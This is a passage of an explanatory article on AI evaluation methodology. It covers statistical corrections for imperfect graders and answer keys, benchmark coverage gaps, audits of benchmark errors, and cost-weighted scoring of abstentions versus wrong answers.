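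accuracy = share right in the graded sample − β · (mean signal in the graded sample − mean signal over all questions)

Suppose there are 200 geometry questions, and experts have graded 20 of the answers and found 14 right, or 70 percent. A second model has scored all 200 answers. Its scores average 0.80 for the 20 graded answers and 0.74 for the full set, so the experts' sample was apparently a little easier than the rest. If β is 0.9, correcting for this 6-point gap lowers the estimate to 70 − 0.9 × 6 = 64.6 percent.

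The second model only has to give higher scores, on the whole, to right answers than to wrong ones. Its scores don't have to be accurate. If it scores every answer 0.1 too high, both averages rise by 0.1 and the correction stays the same. LACE uses the expert grades to estimate β separately for each kind of query, so a signal can count for a lot in algebra and little in geometry. If a signal is useless for some kind, β shrinks toward zero and the method falls back on the expert grades alone.

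Zhang and colleagues tested LACE by evaluating Claude Haiku 3, Ministral 3B and Qwen3 32B on eight benchmarks, using 500 questions from each. With 50, 100 or 200 expert grades, LACE's mean squared error was on average 5.5 times smaller than that of the grades alone, compared with 2.6 times smaller for the next best method. LACE ranked first in all 72 combinations of benchmark, model and number of grades.

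That 5.5 measures how well the method recovers accuracy on those same 500 questions. A user wants accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, where the gain is limited because even perfect grades for all 500 would leave sampling error. Under the researchers' formula, the gain cannot exceed the number of questions divided by the number graded, which is 2.5 when experts grade 200 of 500. The scoring model, Claude Opus 4.6, was also much stronger than the three models it judged, and signals about the best available model may be less informative. In five of the eight benchmarks, the "kinds" differed only in the length of the questions or passages.

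Zhang and colleagues also derive a version of LACE that includes importance weights for a user's own mix of queries. They did not test it on data, and it assumes that accuracy within each kind of query is the same in both settings.

### Operational profiles

Software engineers dealt with changes in use decades before language models existed. A program can be reliable for one customer and unreliable for another who uses different functions. To account for this, engineers used an operational profile, a probability distribution over a program's inputs that gives the relative frequency of each in actual operation. Reliability is then the probability that the program runs without failure for a specified time under that profile.

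Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues adapt this to language models in a framework called HIP-LLM (Hierarchical Imprecise Probability). They define reliability as the probability that a model completes the next n tasks from a given profile without a failure. If the model succeeds on a share p of such tasks and the tasks are independent, its reliability is pⁿ. A model that succeeds 87 percent of the time has about a 25 percent chance of completing ten tasks in a row.

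The profile has two levels. Domains such as coding and reasoning have weights W, and subdomains within each domain, such as basic Python and data science, have weights Ω. The overall success rate is

p = Σ W_i · Σ Ω_ij · θ_ij

where θ_ij is the success rate on subdomain j of domain i. This is the usual weighted average in two steps, but HIP-LLM treats every θ as uncertain. Results on one subdomain also inform the estimate for others in the same domain, so a subdomain with few graded tasks can borrow strength from its neighbours. The framework assumes that success in one domain carries no information about another.

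"Imprecise" refers to the starting beliefs that this kind of statistics needs. Suppose a coin lands heads three times in ten tosses. Someone who began as if they had already seen one head and three tails would put the chance of heads at 4/14, or 29 percent. Someone who began with three heads and one tail would say 6/14, or 43 percent. HIP-LLM calculates results for a whole range of starting beliefs and reports the spread, which almost disappears when there is plenty of data.

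An organisation can build a profile by logging what people ask, sorting the requests into kinds and calculating each kind's share of the total, then repeating this as use changes. A law firm that already has a chatbot could do this in-house. A firm choosing its first chatbot has no logs, and its lawyers' requests may change once they learn what the chatbot does well.

The researchers did not have a real profile either, so they used the sizes of four benchmark datasets as a stand-in. In a simulation with a known overall reliability of 58.6 percent, they compared the correct profile with one based on dataset sizes. The correct profile gave smaller errors with small samples and slightly larger errors with large ones. Most methods produced nearly the same estimate, about 59 percent, with either profile, so the simulation hardly tested how much the profile matters.

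HIP-LLM also assumes that each task starts in a fresh session. Long conversations and agents that work through dependent steps break this assumption. The framework has no protection against the spectrum effect, because it takes θ from a benchmark's version of a subdomain and applies it to the user's version.

### The audit of ten benchmarks

Some queries never reach a benchmark. In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) audited ten widely reused benchmarks to find how much of the underlying population each leaves out. The benchmarks, none of which tests chatbots, cover filling gaps in databases of facts, predicting links between papers or authors, recommending products and places, and retrieving passages of text.

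| Benchmark | Unit counted | Share excluded |
|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | Word meanings | 63.4% |
| YAGO3-10 | Entities in a database of facts | 95.4% |
| FB15k-237 | Entities in a database of facts | Unknown: the original data are no longer distributed |
| ogbl-citation2 | Papers from 2019 | 20.3% |
| ogbl-collab | Pairs of authors | Unknown: needs an outside record of authors |
| Gowalla | Pairs of a user and an item | 99.1% |
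| Amazon-Book | Pairs of a user and an item | 99.97% |
| Yelp2018 | Pairs of a user and an item | Unknown: Yelp's terms restrict the raw data |
| TREC Deep Learning 2019 | Search topics | 78.5% |
| TREC Deep Learning 2020 | Search topics | 73.0% |

Seven benchmarks each exclude between 20 and 99.97 percent of the population they are built from. These percentages are not comparable because the units differ. For example, a recommendation benchmark that keeps a tenth of users and a tenth of items keeps only a hundredth of the user-item pairs. Li counted pairs, which makes the exclusion look more extreme than counting users would.

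Five of the ten datasets have restrictions that their documentation does not fully describe. For example, ogbl-citation2 includes a 2019 paper only if it has at least six references to other papers in the dataset. Someone who relied on the documentation would not know that the scores don't measure performance on papers with few such references.

Li also works out when the missing part could reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose a benchmark excludes a share W of queries, and model A leads model B by Δ on the rest. If A's lead is smaller by c on the excluded queries, its lead on the full population is

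(1 − W) · Δ + W · (Δ − c) = Δ − W · c

The order reverses if c is larger than the break-even threshold, c* = Δ / W. If the benchmark leaves out half of all queries and A leads by 4 points, the threshold is 8 points, so B would have to lead by more than 4 points on the excluded half. Anyone who knows W can calculate the threshold without grading more answers, but finding out whether c exceeds it requires tests on excluded queries.

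Li ran such a test for WN18RR, a benchmark that asks models to complete relations between word meanings. Its source, the lexical database WordNet, is still available. Li trained five models on the fuller database and added a simple baseline that favours popular answers, which gave 15 pairs to compare. Li scored them by AUC, here the chance that a model ranks the right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Adding the excluded word meanings as possible answers reversed the order of one pair. DistMult led ConvE by 0.57 points on the original candidates, so a shift towards ConvE of more than 0.57 / 0.634 = 0.90 points on the excluded candidates would reverse them. The actual shift was 2.53 points, and ConvE led by 1.04 points overall.

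This is weak evidence that exclusion changes rankings. The two models were nearly tied to begin with, and Li did not adjust for making 15 comparisons. The reversal disappeared when Li reweighted the excluded word meanings so that they had as many known links as the included ones, and it did not occur on another common measure, the mean reciprocal rank. In Li's earlier work on predicting chemical modifications of proteins, however, one model's improvement over another on the benchmark became a loss in seven of eight tasks when Li reconstructed the negative cases.

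### Benchmarks as distributions over difficulty

A similar threshold exists for a change in difficulty. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) proposes placing every question on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). A benchmark is then a distribution over that scale, and a user's own questions are another. The distance between the two distributions, d, is the average distance that questions would have to move along the scale to turn one into the other. Suppose that between any two points on the scale, the gap between two models changes by at most L times the difference in difficulty. Switching from the benchmark to the user's questions can then change the overall gap by at most L · d, so a model that leads by more than that on the benchmark will also lead on the user's questions.

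The researchers estimated difficulty for 25 benchmarks, using results from at least 12 models for each. They had no distribution of real users' questions, so they compared each benchmark with an even spread across the difficulty scale, which is only a neutral default that few users' questions would follow. Ten of the 25 benchmarks were at a distance of 0.10 or more from the even spread, including MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, at 0.164. If the gap between two models varies by no more than 20 points across the scale, a model that leads by more than 3.3 points on MATH-500 would still lead on an even spread.

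But L is unknown unless somebody publishes results by difficulty. The researchers' method of estimating difficulty doesn't help, because they used its simplest version, which assumes that a stronger model does better at every level of difficulty. If that were exactly true, a change in difficulty could never reverse a ranking.

Eight of the 25 benchmarks also had an empty stretch covering at least a tenth of the scale. Repeating the existing questions cannot reveal an improvement confined to such a stretch. On AIME 2024, a mathematics contest with 30 questions, the five largest empty stretches cover half of the scale. Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing questions to fill such stretches. Adding three new questions per benchmark reduced the combined length of the three largest empty stretches by 21 to 39 percent.

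### The case for a single score

One number may still be enough for choosing between models, because the buyer needs to know which is better more than the exact accuracy of each. If model A beats model B on every kind of query, it wins under any mix. Even if B wins on a few kinds, A stays ahead unless those kinds make up enough of the buyer's work.

Models often keep their ranking when the questions change. Li compared the order of models on SWE-bench, a set of real software repair tasks, with their order on two smaller versions of it. Of 276 pairs of models, 4 swapped places on one version and 2 on the other, no more than random selection would produce. Li also compared the order of models on all MMLU questions with their order on the questions that also appear in MMLU-Pro, a harder version. Many more pairs swapped places, 261 of 2,775, mostly because weak models were close to guessing on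 the harder questions. Among models that scored at least 30 percent on those questions, only 7 of 595 pairs swapped.

Models that score well on one benchmark also tend to score well on quite different ones. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a July 2026 leaderboard on which 96 model configurations had results for all 12 benchmarks, which ranged from scientific knowledge to paid professional work. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79, and a single underlying dimension accounted for 79 percent of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75 percent of the variation across 10 benchmarks and 156 models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier studies that reported average correlations of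 0.56 and 0.73. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that a single capability number for each model predicted its scores on many benchmarks well.

A model that does well on a physics exam will therefore usually do well on contracts too. But if scores follow a normal distribution, a rank correlation of 0.79 means that two randomly chosen models will be in the same order on two benchmarks only about four times in five.

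Much of the correlation also comes from progress over time. New models beat old ones at nearly everything, so benchmarks agree strongly in any collection that mixes the two. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for half of the variation in the main factor, and adjusting for it cut that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5 percent to about 60 percent. The correlation is therefore less useful to a buyer comparing models released around the same time. Zhu also found that several factors predicted a model's score on a benchmark left out of the analysis slightly better than one factor did, though the advantage depended on the statistical method.

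Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, suggests that models have become more specialised. One dimension explained 92 percent of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64 percent among those released from September 2024. Developers began to train models to reason at length before answering at the start of that later period. The later group has only four models, too few to establish a trend, and Zhu's larger and more recent collection still has one dominant dimension.

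### Near-ties and decisions about level

Buyers usually choose from a shortlist of leading models with similar scores, where a ranking is least dependable. Li cites an analysis of SWE-bench Verified that found no statistically significant difference between any two neighbours among the top thirty entries. Li also describes a study of models descended from Llama and from Qwen, two families that were almost tied overall. Researchers sorted the questions by two features that predicted which family would do better. Depending on which questions they kept, either family could lead by 6 to 11 points.

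Specialised strengths matter most in such cases. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that one model may be better at coding and another at tasks that involve images. It cites an analysis in which the second most important dimension of benchmark scores was a profile of strong coding but weaker vision and mathematics, common in Claude models. For a company that needs software, a separate coding score is more useful than a two-point lead in a general average.

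A ranking also cannot show whether the best model is good enough. Suppose a firm can have a person check each answer for $2, and an uncaught error costs it $40 on average. Checking every answer saves money if more than 5 percent of answers are wrong. The leading model might be wrong 3 percent of the time on a benchmark and 8 percent of the time on the firm's own queries, and still rank first on both. If the firm relied on the benchmark figure, it would skip the checks and lose an average of $3.20 per answer to errors, $1.20 more than the checks would have cost.

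## How much does the grading distort the score?

Reweighting a score or using it to rank models helps only if the underlying grades are correct. A benchmark's answer key can be wrong, like a medical reference standard, and the person or program that applies it can also make mistakes. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* describes three common faults: questions with several reasonable readings but only one accepted answer, wrong answers in the key, and graders that reject right answers, such as a program that accepts "4" but not "$4.00".

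Wrong answer keys distort high scores the most. If 3 percent of a benchmark's keys are wrong, a model that is right 98 percent of the time will score about 95 percent, and most of its apparent errors will be errors in the key. A model that is right half the time will lose only 1.5 points.

### Errors in popular benchmarks

*Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic-language model, cites an older estimate that an average of at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong across ten standard test sets. Its own audit of Arabic benchmarks removed 5.3 percent of 69,168 questions. The share removed ranged from 0.6 percent on one benchmark to 18.2 percent on a medical one, so a typical error rate is a poor guide to any particular benchmark.

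By early 2025, leading models scored about 95 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Many researchers considered such benchmarks solved and blamed the remaining errors on mistakes in the answer key. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked this belief on samples from 15 benchmarks. They gave each question to several models and inspected every question that any model got wrong. They then corrected mistakes in the answer key and deleted badly written questions to produce "platinum" benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible.

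| Benchmark | Questions in original sample | Average errors per model before cleaning | After cleaning | Share of errors due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 300 | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 300 | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

The belief was therefore about half right for GSM8K and mostly wrong for Winograd. Some of the real errors followed a pattern that the bad labels had hidden. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 students by 6 seats per bus to get 737 buses, then rounded up to 738 as if there were a remainder. It made this mistake on 20 percent of similar problems whose answer was prime.

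Vendrow and colleagues found faults in 27 of the 300 GSM8K questions, or 9 percent, although their introduction gives 5 percent. The average model disagreed with the original answer key on only about ten questions, so models often gave the key's answer to a faulty question. They may have read an ambiguous question as its writer did, or seen it in training. The method misses a faulty question when every model agrees with the key, so it finds errors that lower scores more easily than errors that raise them.

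When scores are close, such faults can also decide the ranking. Stanford AI Lab reports that DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score among the models compared on GSM8K and rose to second place after corrections. In a separate check of how one public leaderboard graded the first 100 questions, about 30 were invalid, nearly all because of the grading program.

### Audits of newer benchmarks

Researchers have since found errors in much harder benchmarks. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge in many fields. They confirmed 668 as they stood, revised 1,143 and could not resolve the other 689. Models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam, with GPT-5.2 rising from 33 to 43 percent. Scores rose by 30 to 40 points on questions where they had changed the wording or the answer, which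 implies that such questions made up about a quarter of those scored. Many of the other revisions changed only the written explanation, which does not affect the score.

The reviewers consulted models' answers, which may have biased the new key towards answers that models tend to give. They also worked for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models in the comparison. But Qwen3-Max gained no more than its rivals. The order of the models also stayed the same except for one broken tie, so the old exam ranked them adequately even though it was a poor measure of their knowledge.

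Mathematics and programming benchmarks had similar flaws. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 update of this research-level mathematics benchmark addressed errors in 42 percent of its problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports material flaws in 59.4 percent of 138 audited software repair tasks. The audit covered only tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve, so the figure does not apply to all 500 tasks in the benchmark. The flawed tasks make up about 16 percent of the benchmark, and there may be more among the tasks that were not audited.

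OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after another audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the successor's tasks are broken. Some tests reject working code because it differs from the original programmer's solution, and others check so little that an incomplete repair passes. The best models had reached 80.3 percent. The sound tasks can account for at most about 70 points of that score, so at least ten points must have come from broken tasks.

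Old benchmarks still contain errors too. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a December study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who compared the answers of 12 models on 5,406 MMLU questions. The 63 wrong keys are about 1.2 percent of those questions. Errors also spread, because developers often build new benchmarks from old ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) traces some wrong labels to the datasets that later benchmarks copied them from.

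Researchers still test whether models are dependable on easy questions, as the platinum benchmarks did. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often models get such questions right every time. The top score is 92.4 percent.

### Correcting for an AI grader's errors

When an AI model grades answers, it acts as a diagnostic test for correctness. Its sensitivity (Se) is the share of right answers that it accepts, and its specificity (Sp) is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the true accuracy is p, the observed score includes the right answers that the grader accepts and the wrong ones that it lets through:

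observed = Se·p + (1 − Sp)·(1 − p) = (Se + Sp − 1)·p + (1 − Sp)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (observed + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate the prevalence of a disease from an imperfect screening test. Here, accuracy takes the place of prevalence.

Suppose a grader accepts 95 percent of right answers and rejects 80 percent of wrong ones. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, the grader accepts 57 of the 60 right answers and 8 of the 40 wrong ones, so the observed score is 65 percent. The correction recovers the true score: (0.65 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60 percent.

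| True accuracy | Right answers accepted, per 100 | Wrong answers accepted, per 100 | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28.5 | 14 | 42.5% |
| 60% | 57 | 8 | 65% |
| 80% | 76 | 4 | 80% |
| 90% | 85.5 | 2 | 87.5% |

This grader gives too high a score to models whose true accuracy is below 80 percent and too low a score to those above it. At 80 percent, the two kinds of error cancel. The observed score rises by only 0.75 points for each point of true accuracy, so it understates any improvement by a quarter. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1, it would accept right and wrong answers equally often, and no formula could recover the true accuracy from the score.

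### Estimating the grader's error rates

Evaluators rarely know a grader's sensitivity and specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, first posted in 2025, estimate them from a calibration set of answers that both people and the AI have graded. They put these estimates into the correction formula and calculate a 95 percent confidence interval, a range that should contain the true accuracy in 95 percent of repeated studies. The interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this variance on each side:

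variance = [O(1 − O)/n + (1 − p)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here O is the observed score, n is the number of test answers the AI graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the calibration set. The first term reflects the limited number of test answers, and the other two reflect uncertainty about the grader. The published interval is also adjusted slightly for small samples.

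With 1,000 test answers and a calibration set of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the corrected accuracy in the example is 60 percent, plus or minus 6.7 points. An ordinary interval around the raw score, 65 percent plus or minus 3 points, is narrower but excludes the true value. Even with unlimited test answers, the corrected margin would be 5.4 points because the grader's reliability would still be uncertain.

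Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with a grader that had 90 percent sensitivity and 70 percent specificity. They ran 10,000 trials at each of 21 levels of true accuracy. The interval around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few levels where the grader's errors nearly cancelled out. The corrected interval contained it about 95 percent of the time.

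People who have graded 200 answers could report the share that are right without using an AI grader. If those answers were a random sample from the model under test, the margin in the example would be 6.8 points, so the AI grader would add almost nothing. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven AI judges was accurate enough to improve on human grades alone on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

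An AI grader saves more work when evaluators use one calibration set for many models, but those models will differ in accuracy. Suppose the calibration answers came from an older model that was right 80 percent of the time, and the new model is right 60 percent of the time. The table compares five methods, using the same grader as before and ignoring sampling error.

| Method | What it assumes about the new model | Estimate |
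|---|---|---|
| Report the raw score | The grader makes no net error | 65% |
| Report the human grades from the calibration set | Accuracy is still 80% | 80% |
| Add the average gap between human and AI grades | The gap is still zero | 65% |
| Use the predictive values of the AI's verdicts | 95% of accepted answers and 20% of rejected ones are right | 69% |
| Correct for sensitivity and specificity | The grader still accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones | 60% |

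Predictive values and the average gap change when the new model is less accurate, but sensitivity and specificity may not. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, the test answers had a true accuracy of 50 percent, and the accuracy of the calibration answers varied from 25 to 75 percent. Only the correction based on sensitivity and specificity remained unbiased across that range.

The other corrections can be more precise when the calibration answers come from the same population as the test answers, as they do in LACE.

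### When the grader's error rates change

The correction assumes that the grader errs at the same rates on new answers as on the calibration set. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the length or style of an answer may break this assumption. A spectrum effect in the grader would also break it, since a grader may judge an easy arithmetic answer more accurately than a complicated formula.

In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) had five models answer 4,181 competition mathematics problems and used two AI graders, GPT-5 mini and the older Omni-Judge. The choice of grader changed which model came first. For one model, Omni-Judge gave a score 3.3 points lower than GPT-5 mini's on the easiest problems and 12.0 points lower on the hardest. For two others, Omni-Judge gave the higher score on the hardest problems.

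Two mathematicians examined 100 disagreements between the graders over GPT-5's answers. In the cases where the benchmark was not at fault, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4 percent of the time, mainly because it treated equivalent expressions as different. The sample excludes cases where both graders made the same mistake, so it does not give either grader's overall error rate. But the uneven gaps make it unlikely that one pair of error rates could correct Omni-Judge's scores for every model and level of difficulty.

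A correction based on the wrong error rates can be worse than none. Suppose that on harder questions the example grader still rejects 80 percent of wrong answers but accepts only 80 percent of right ones. A model with 60 percent accuracy would then score 56 percent. Correcting that score with the old sensitivity of 95 percent would lower it to 48 percent, further from the true accuracy.

Lee and colleagues suggest measuring error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, but each group then needs its own human grades. The rates also go out of date when evaluators switch to a newer grader. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested AI systems that look for errors in policy research papers. The share of errors the best system found rose from about 30 to 99 percent in 18 months.

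### AI-written labels and rare diseases

Labelling errors can distort measured sensitivity and specificity more than they distort overall accuracy. Hospitals that evaluate image-reading AI often lack the staff to label every scan, so they may have a language model extract the diagnosis from the radiologist's written report. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated the effects of errors in those labels.

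In one simulation, a perfect image-reading model examined 10,000 patients, 1,000 of whom had the disease. The language model whose labels were used for grading marked all 1,000 as ill, but it also marked 10 percent of the healthy patients, or 900 people, as ill. The image-reading model therefore appeared to detect only 1,000 of 1,900 ill patients, a sensitivity of 53 percent. The paper's abstract attributes this result to a labeller with 95 percent specificity, but such a labeller would give an apparent sensitivity of 69 percent.

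At 90 percent prevalence, the labelling errors mainly distort specificity instead. If the language model misses 10 percent of the 9,000 ill patients, it labels 900 of them healthy, along with the 1,000 who truly are. The perfect image-reading model then appears to have a specificity of 53 percent. A hospital therefore needs a labeller that seldom mislabels healthy patients to measure sensitivity for a rare disease, and one that seldom misses ill patients to measure specificity for a very common disease.

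These results are for a perfect image-reading model. For an imperfect one, the distortion also depends on whether the model and the labeller make mistakes on the same patients. Chavoshi and colleagues considered a model with 80 percent sensitivity and specificity, a labeller with 90 percent for both, and a prevalence of 30 percent. Measured sensitivity could range from 61.8 to 81.6 percent, and would be about 68 percent if the mistakes were independent. Independence is plausible when one system reads scans and the other reads reports, but less so when a chatbot grades a similar chatbot's answers. Mistakes shared by the two chatbots would raise the score.

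### What a confidence interval covers

Even with perfect grades, a score depends partly on which questions the benchmark happens to include. For an accuracy A on N independent questions, the usual 95 percent margin is

margin = 1.96 · √(A(1 − A)/N)

A score of 90 percent has a margin of error of 1.9 points with 1,000 questions and 5.9 points with 100. If the questions are a random sample from a larger pool, this margin covers the chance variation in which questions were drawn. It does not cover wrong answer keys, a biased grader, a different choice of prompt or a user whose questions come from another pool. Adding questions reduces only sampling error. With 100,000 answers, the example grader's raw score would have a margin of only 0.3 points, but it would still be 65 percent when the true accuracy was 60 percent. Wrong keys are a particular problem when the claimed error rate is very small,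 since a benchmark with 1 percent wrong keys cannot by itself confirm an error rate of 0.1 percent.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* illustrates how large sampling error can be. OpenAI, which had funded the benchmark, had access to the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 non-public problems in the hardest tier, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the first group and 55 percent of the second, although the first score should have been higher if OpenAI's access had helped the model. Epoch AI reported that the 30-point gap was not statistically significant. A standard exact test gives about a 7 percent chance of a gap at least this unlikely if the model was equally good at both groups. That calculation assumes every answer key is correct, but in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the tier's 50 problems, which included two public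 ones.

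## Which kinds of error does one figure combine?

Even with perfect grading, a single accuracy figure counts very different kinds of failure equally. A system may give a wrong answer, or it may abstain by declining to answer or saying that it does not know. A wrong answer may be harmless, like a misspelt street name, or harmful, like a drug dose ten times too high. The user may notice the error immediately or never. The system may make the same mistake every time or only on some attempts.

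### Expected loss

Assigning a cost to each type of error separates what accuracy merges. If a system makes n_j errors of type j on a set of queries, and each one costs c_j, the total loss is

L = Σ n_j · c_j

Dividing L by the number of queries gives the expected loss per query. Suppose two systems each answer 900 of 1,000 queries correctly. An abstention counts as a loss of 1, because the user has to look elsewhere, and a wrong answer counts as a loss of 10.

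| | System A | Loss | System B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 900 | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| Abstained | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | 20 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | **280** | 1,000 | **1,000** |

Both systems are 90 percent accurate, but System B's loss is more than three times System A's. Even a system that was 95 percent accurate, with 950 right answers and 50 wrong ones, would have a loss of 500, still well above System A's. It would be the better choice only if a wrong answer were less than about 2.7 times as bad as an abstention. That could be true for someone looking for gift ideas but is unlikely to be true for a pharmacist.

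The formula can include any type of error to which a user can assign a penalty. In the voting study, for example, fewer than half of the erroneous answers could have misled a voter, so giving them all the same penalty would exaggerate the harm. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, also count a justified abstention as a success. If all 80 of System A's abstentions were justified, its success rate would be 98 percent by their definition. But a system could then reach 100 percent by declining every query it might get wrong, so somebody has to judge which abstentions were justified.

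### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

Plain accuracy gives zero for both abstentions and wrong answers, so a model loses nothing by guessing. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that can correctly answer 600 of 1,000 questions and abstains on the rest scores 60 percent. If it guesses at random instead, it scores about 70 percent and gives about 300 wrong answers. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examines four widely used benchmarks and finds that none gives credit for abstaining. On open-ended questions, a random guess is almost never right, but guessing still raises the expected score if the model's best guess has some chance of being right. Developers who use such scores as rewards in training teach the model to guess.

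The incentive to guess matters less when comparing how much models know. If every model answers every question, they all benefit from lucky guesses, and the model that knows most will usually still come first. The score misleads readers if they take it as evidence of how a model behaves when it does not know the answer.

Penalising wrong answers gives a system a reason to abstain when it is unsure. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a study of AI systems that look up documents before they answer, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −4 for a wrong answer. A system with probability p of being right can expect p − 4(1 − p) points from answering, which is positive only if p is above 80 percent. In general, if a wrong answer scores r times as far below a right answer as an abstention does (here r = 5), a system should answer only when its chance of being right is above 1 − 1/r.

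| Scoring rule | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Cost of a wrong answer, in abstentions | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| One point off | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 50% |
| *Why RAGs Hallucinate* | 1 | 0 | −4 | 5 | 80% |
| Systems A and B above | 1 | 0 | −9 | 10 | 90% |

The study did not tell the systems about the penalty because it was designed to measure how readily commercial products abstain by default. But no default suits every user. A product that answers whenever it is at least 60 percent sure does well if a wrong answer is as bad as two abstentions, and badly if it is as bad as five.

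### Benchmarks that count abstentions

*AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), from the AI-testing company Artificial Analysis, reports three scores for the same answers to factual questions. The first is plain accuracy. The second, a net score from −100 to 100, deducts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for an abstention. The third, the hallucination rate, is the share of a model's failures that are wrong answers rather than abstentions or partial answers.

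Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score. The following breakdown is approximate and inferred from the published figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 36% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 would be the better choice for someone who considers a wrong answer no worse than an abstention. Gemini 4 Carbon is better once a wrong answer is about one and a half times as bad as an abstention. If it is ten times as bad, as in the earlier example, Claude's loss is nearly three times Gemini's.

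Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11 percent means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 11 percent of the time, not that 11 percent of its answers were wrong. A nearly useless model can also have a very low rate. On the benchmark's earlier version, described in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the lowest rate was 1 percent, for a model with only about a billion parameters. A model that small can store few facts, and it presumably declined to answer almost everything it did not know.

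That earlier version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. When Artificial Analysis introduced it, the best model had a net score of 4.8 and only three models scored above zero. The current best score, 54, comes from a harder set, because the company has since removed questions that models had mastered. Developers have evidently made progress on this problem, but one of the most accurate models still gives a wrong answer to more than a fifth of the questions.

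In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two older small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each had an accuracy of 38.8 percent when describing people, places and other subjects. But Llama gave wrong descriptions of 30.0 percent of the subjects and Gemma of 58.7 percent, mostly because Llama abstained more often. Models can also abstain too often. On the same benchmark, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions, which would leave users to find those answers elsewhere.

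### Net benefit

Doctors have a long-established way of weighing harmful errors against less harmful ones. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reviewed 32 measures of performance for models that estimate the probability of a disease or other outcome. They recommend that every study report a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit:

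net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) · t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, N is the number of patients, and t is the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor would treat. The threshold t reflects how bad each error is relative to the other. A surgeon who would operate at a 10 percent chance of cancer accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one, so each false positive counts one-ninth (0.1/0.9) as much as a true positive.

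Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant so surgeons can choose between advanced and conservative surgery. In a study of 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour. The table shows ADNEX's results at the 10 percent threshold and three comparisons calculated from the same formula. One comparison is an invented model that makes as many errors as ADNEX but misses more cancers.

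| Policy | Cancers missed | Unnecessary advanced surgery | Accuracy | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use ADNEX | 20 | 164 | 79% | 0.443 |
| Use the invented model | 92 | 92 | 79% | 0.371 |
| Advanced surgery for everyone | 0 | 460 | 49% | 0.428 |
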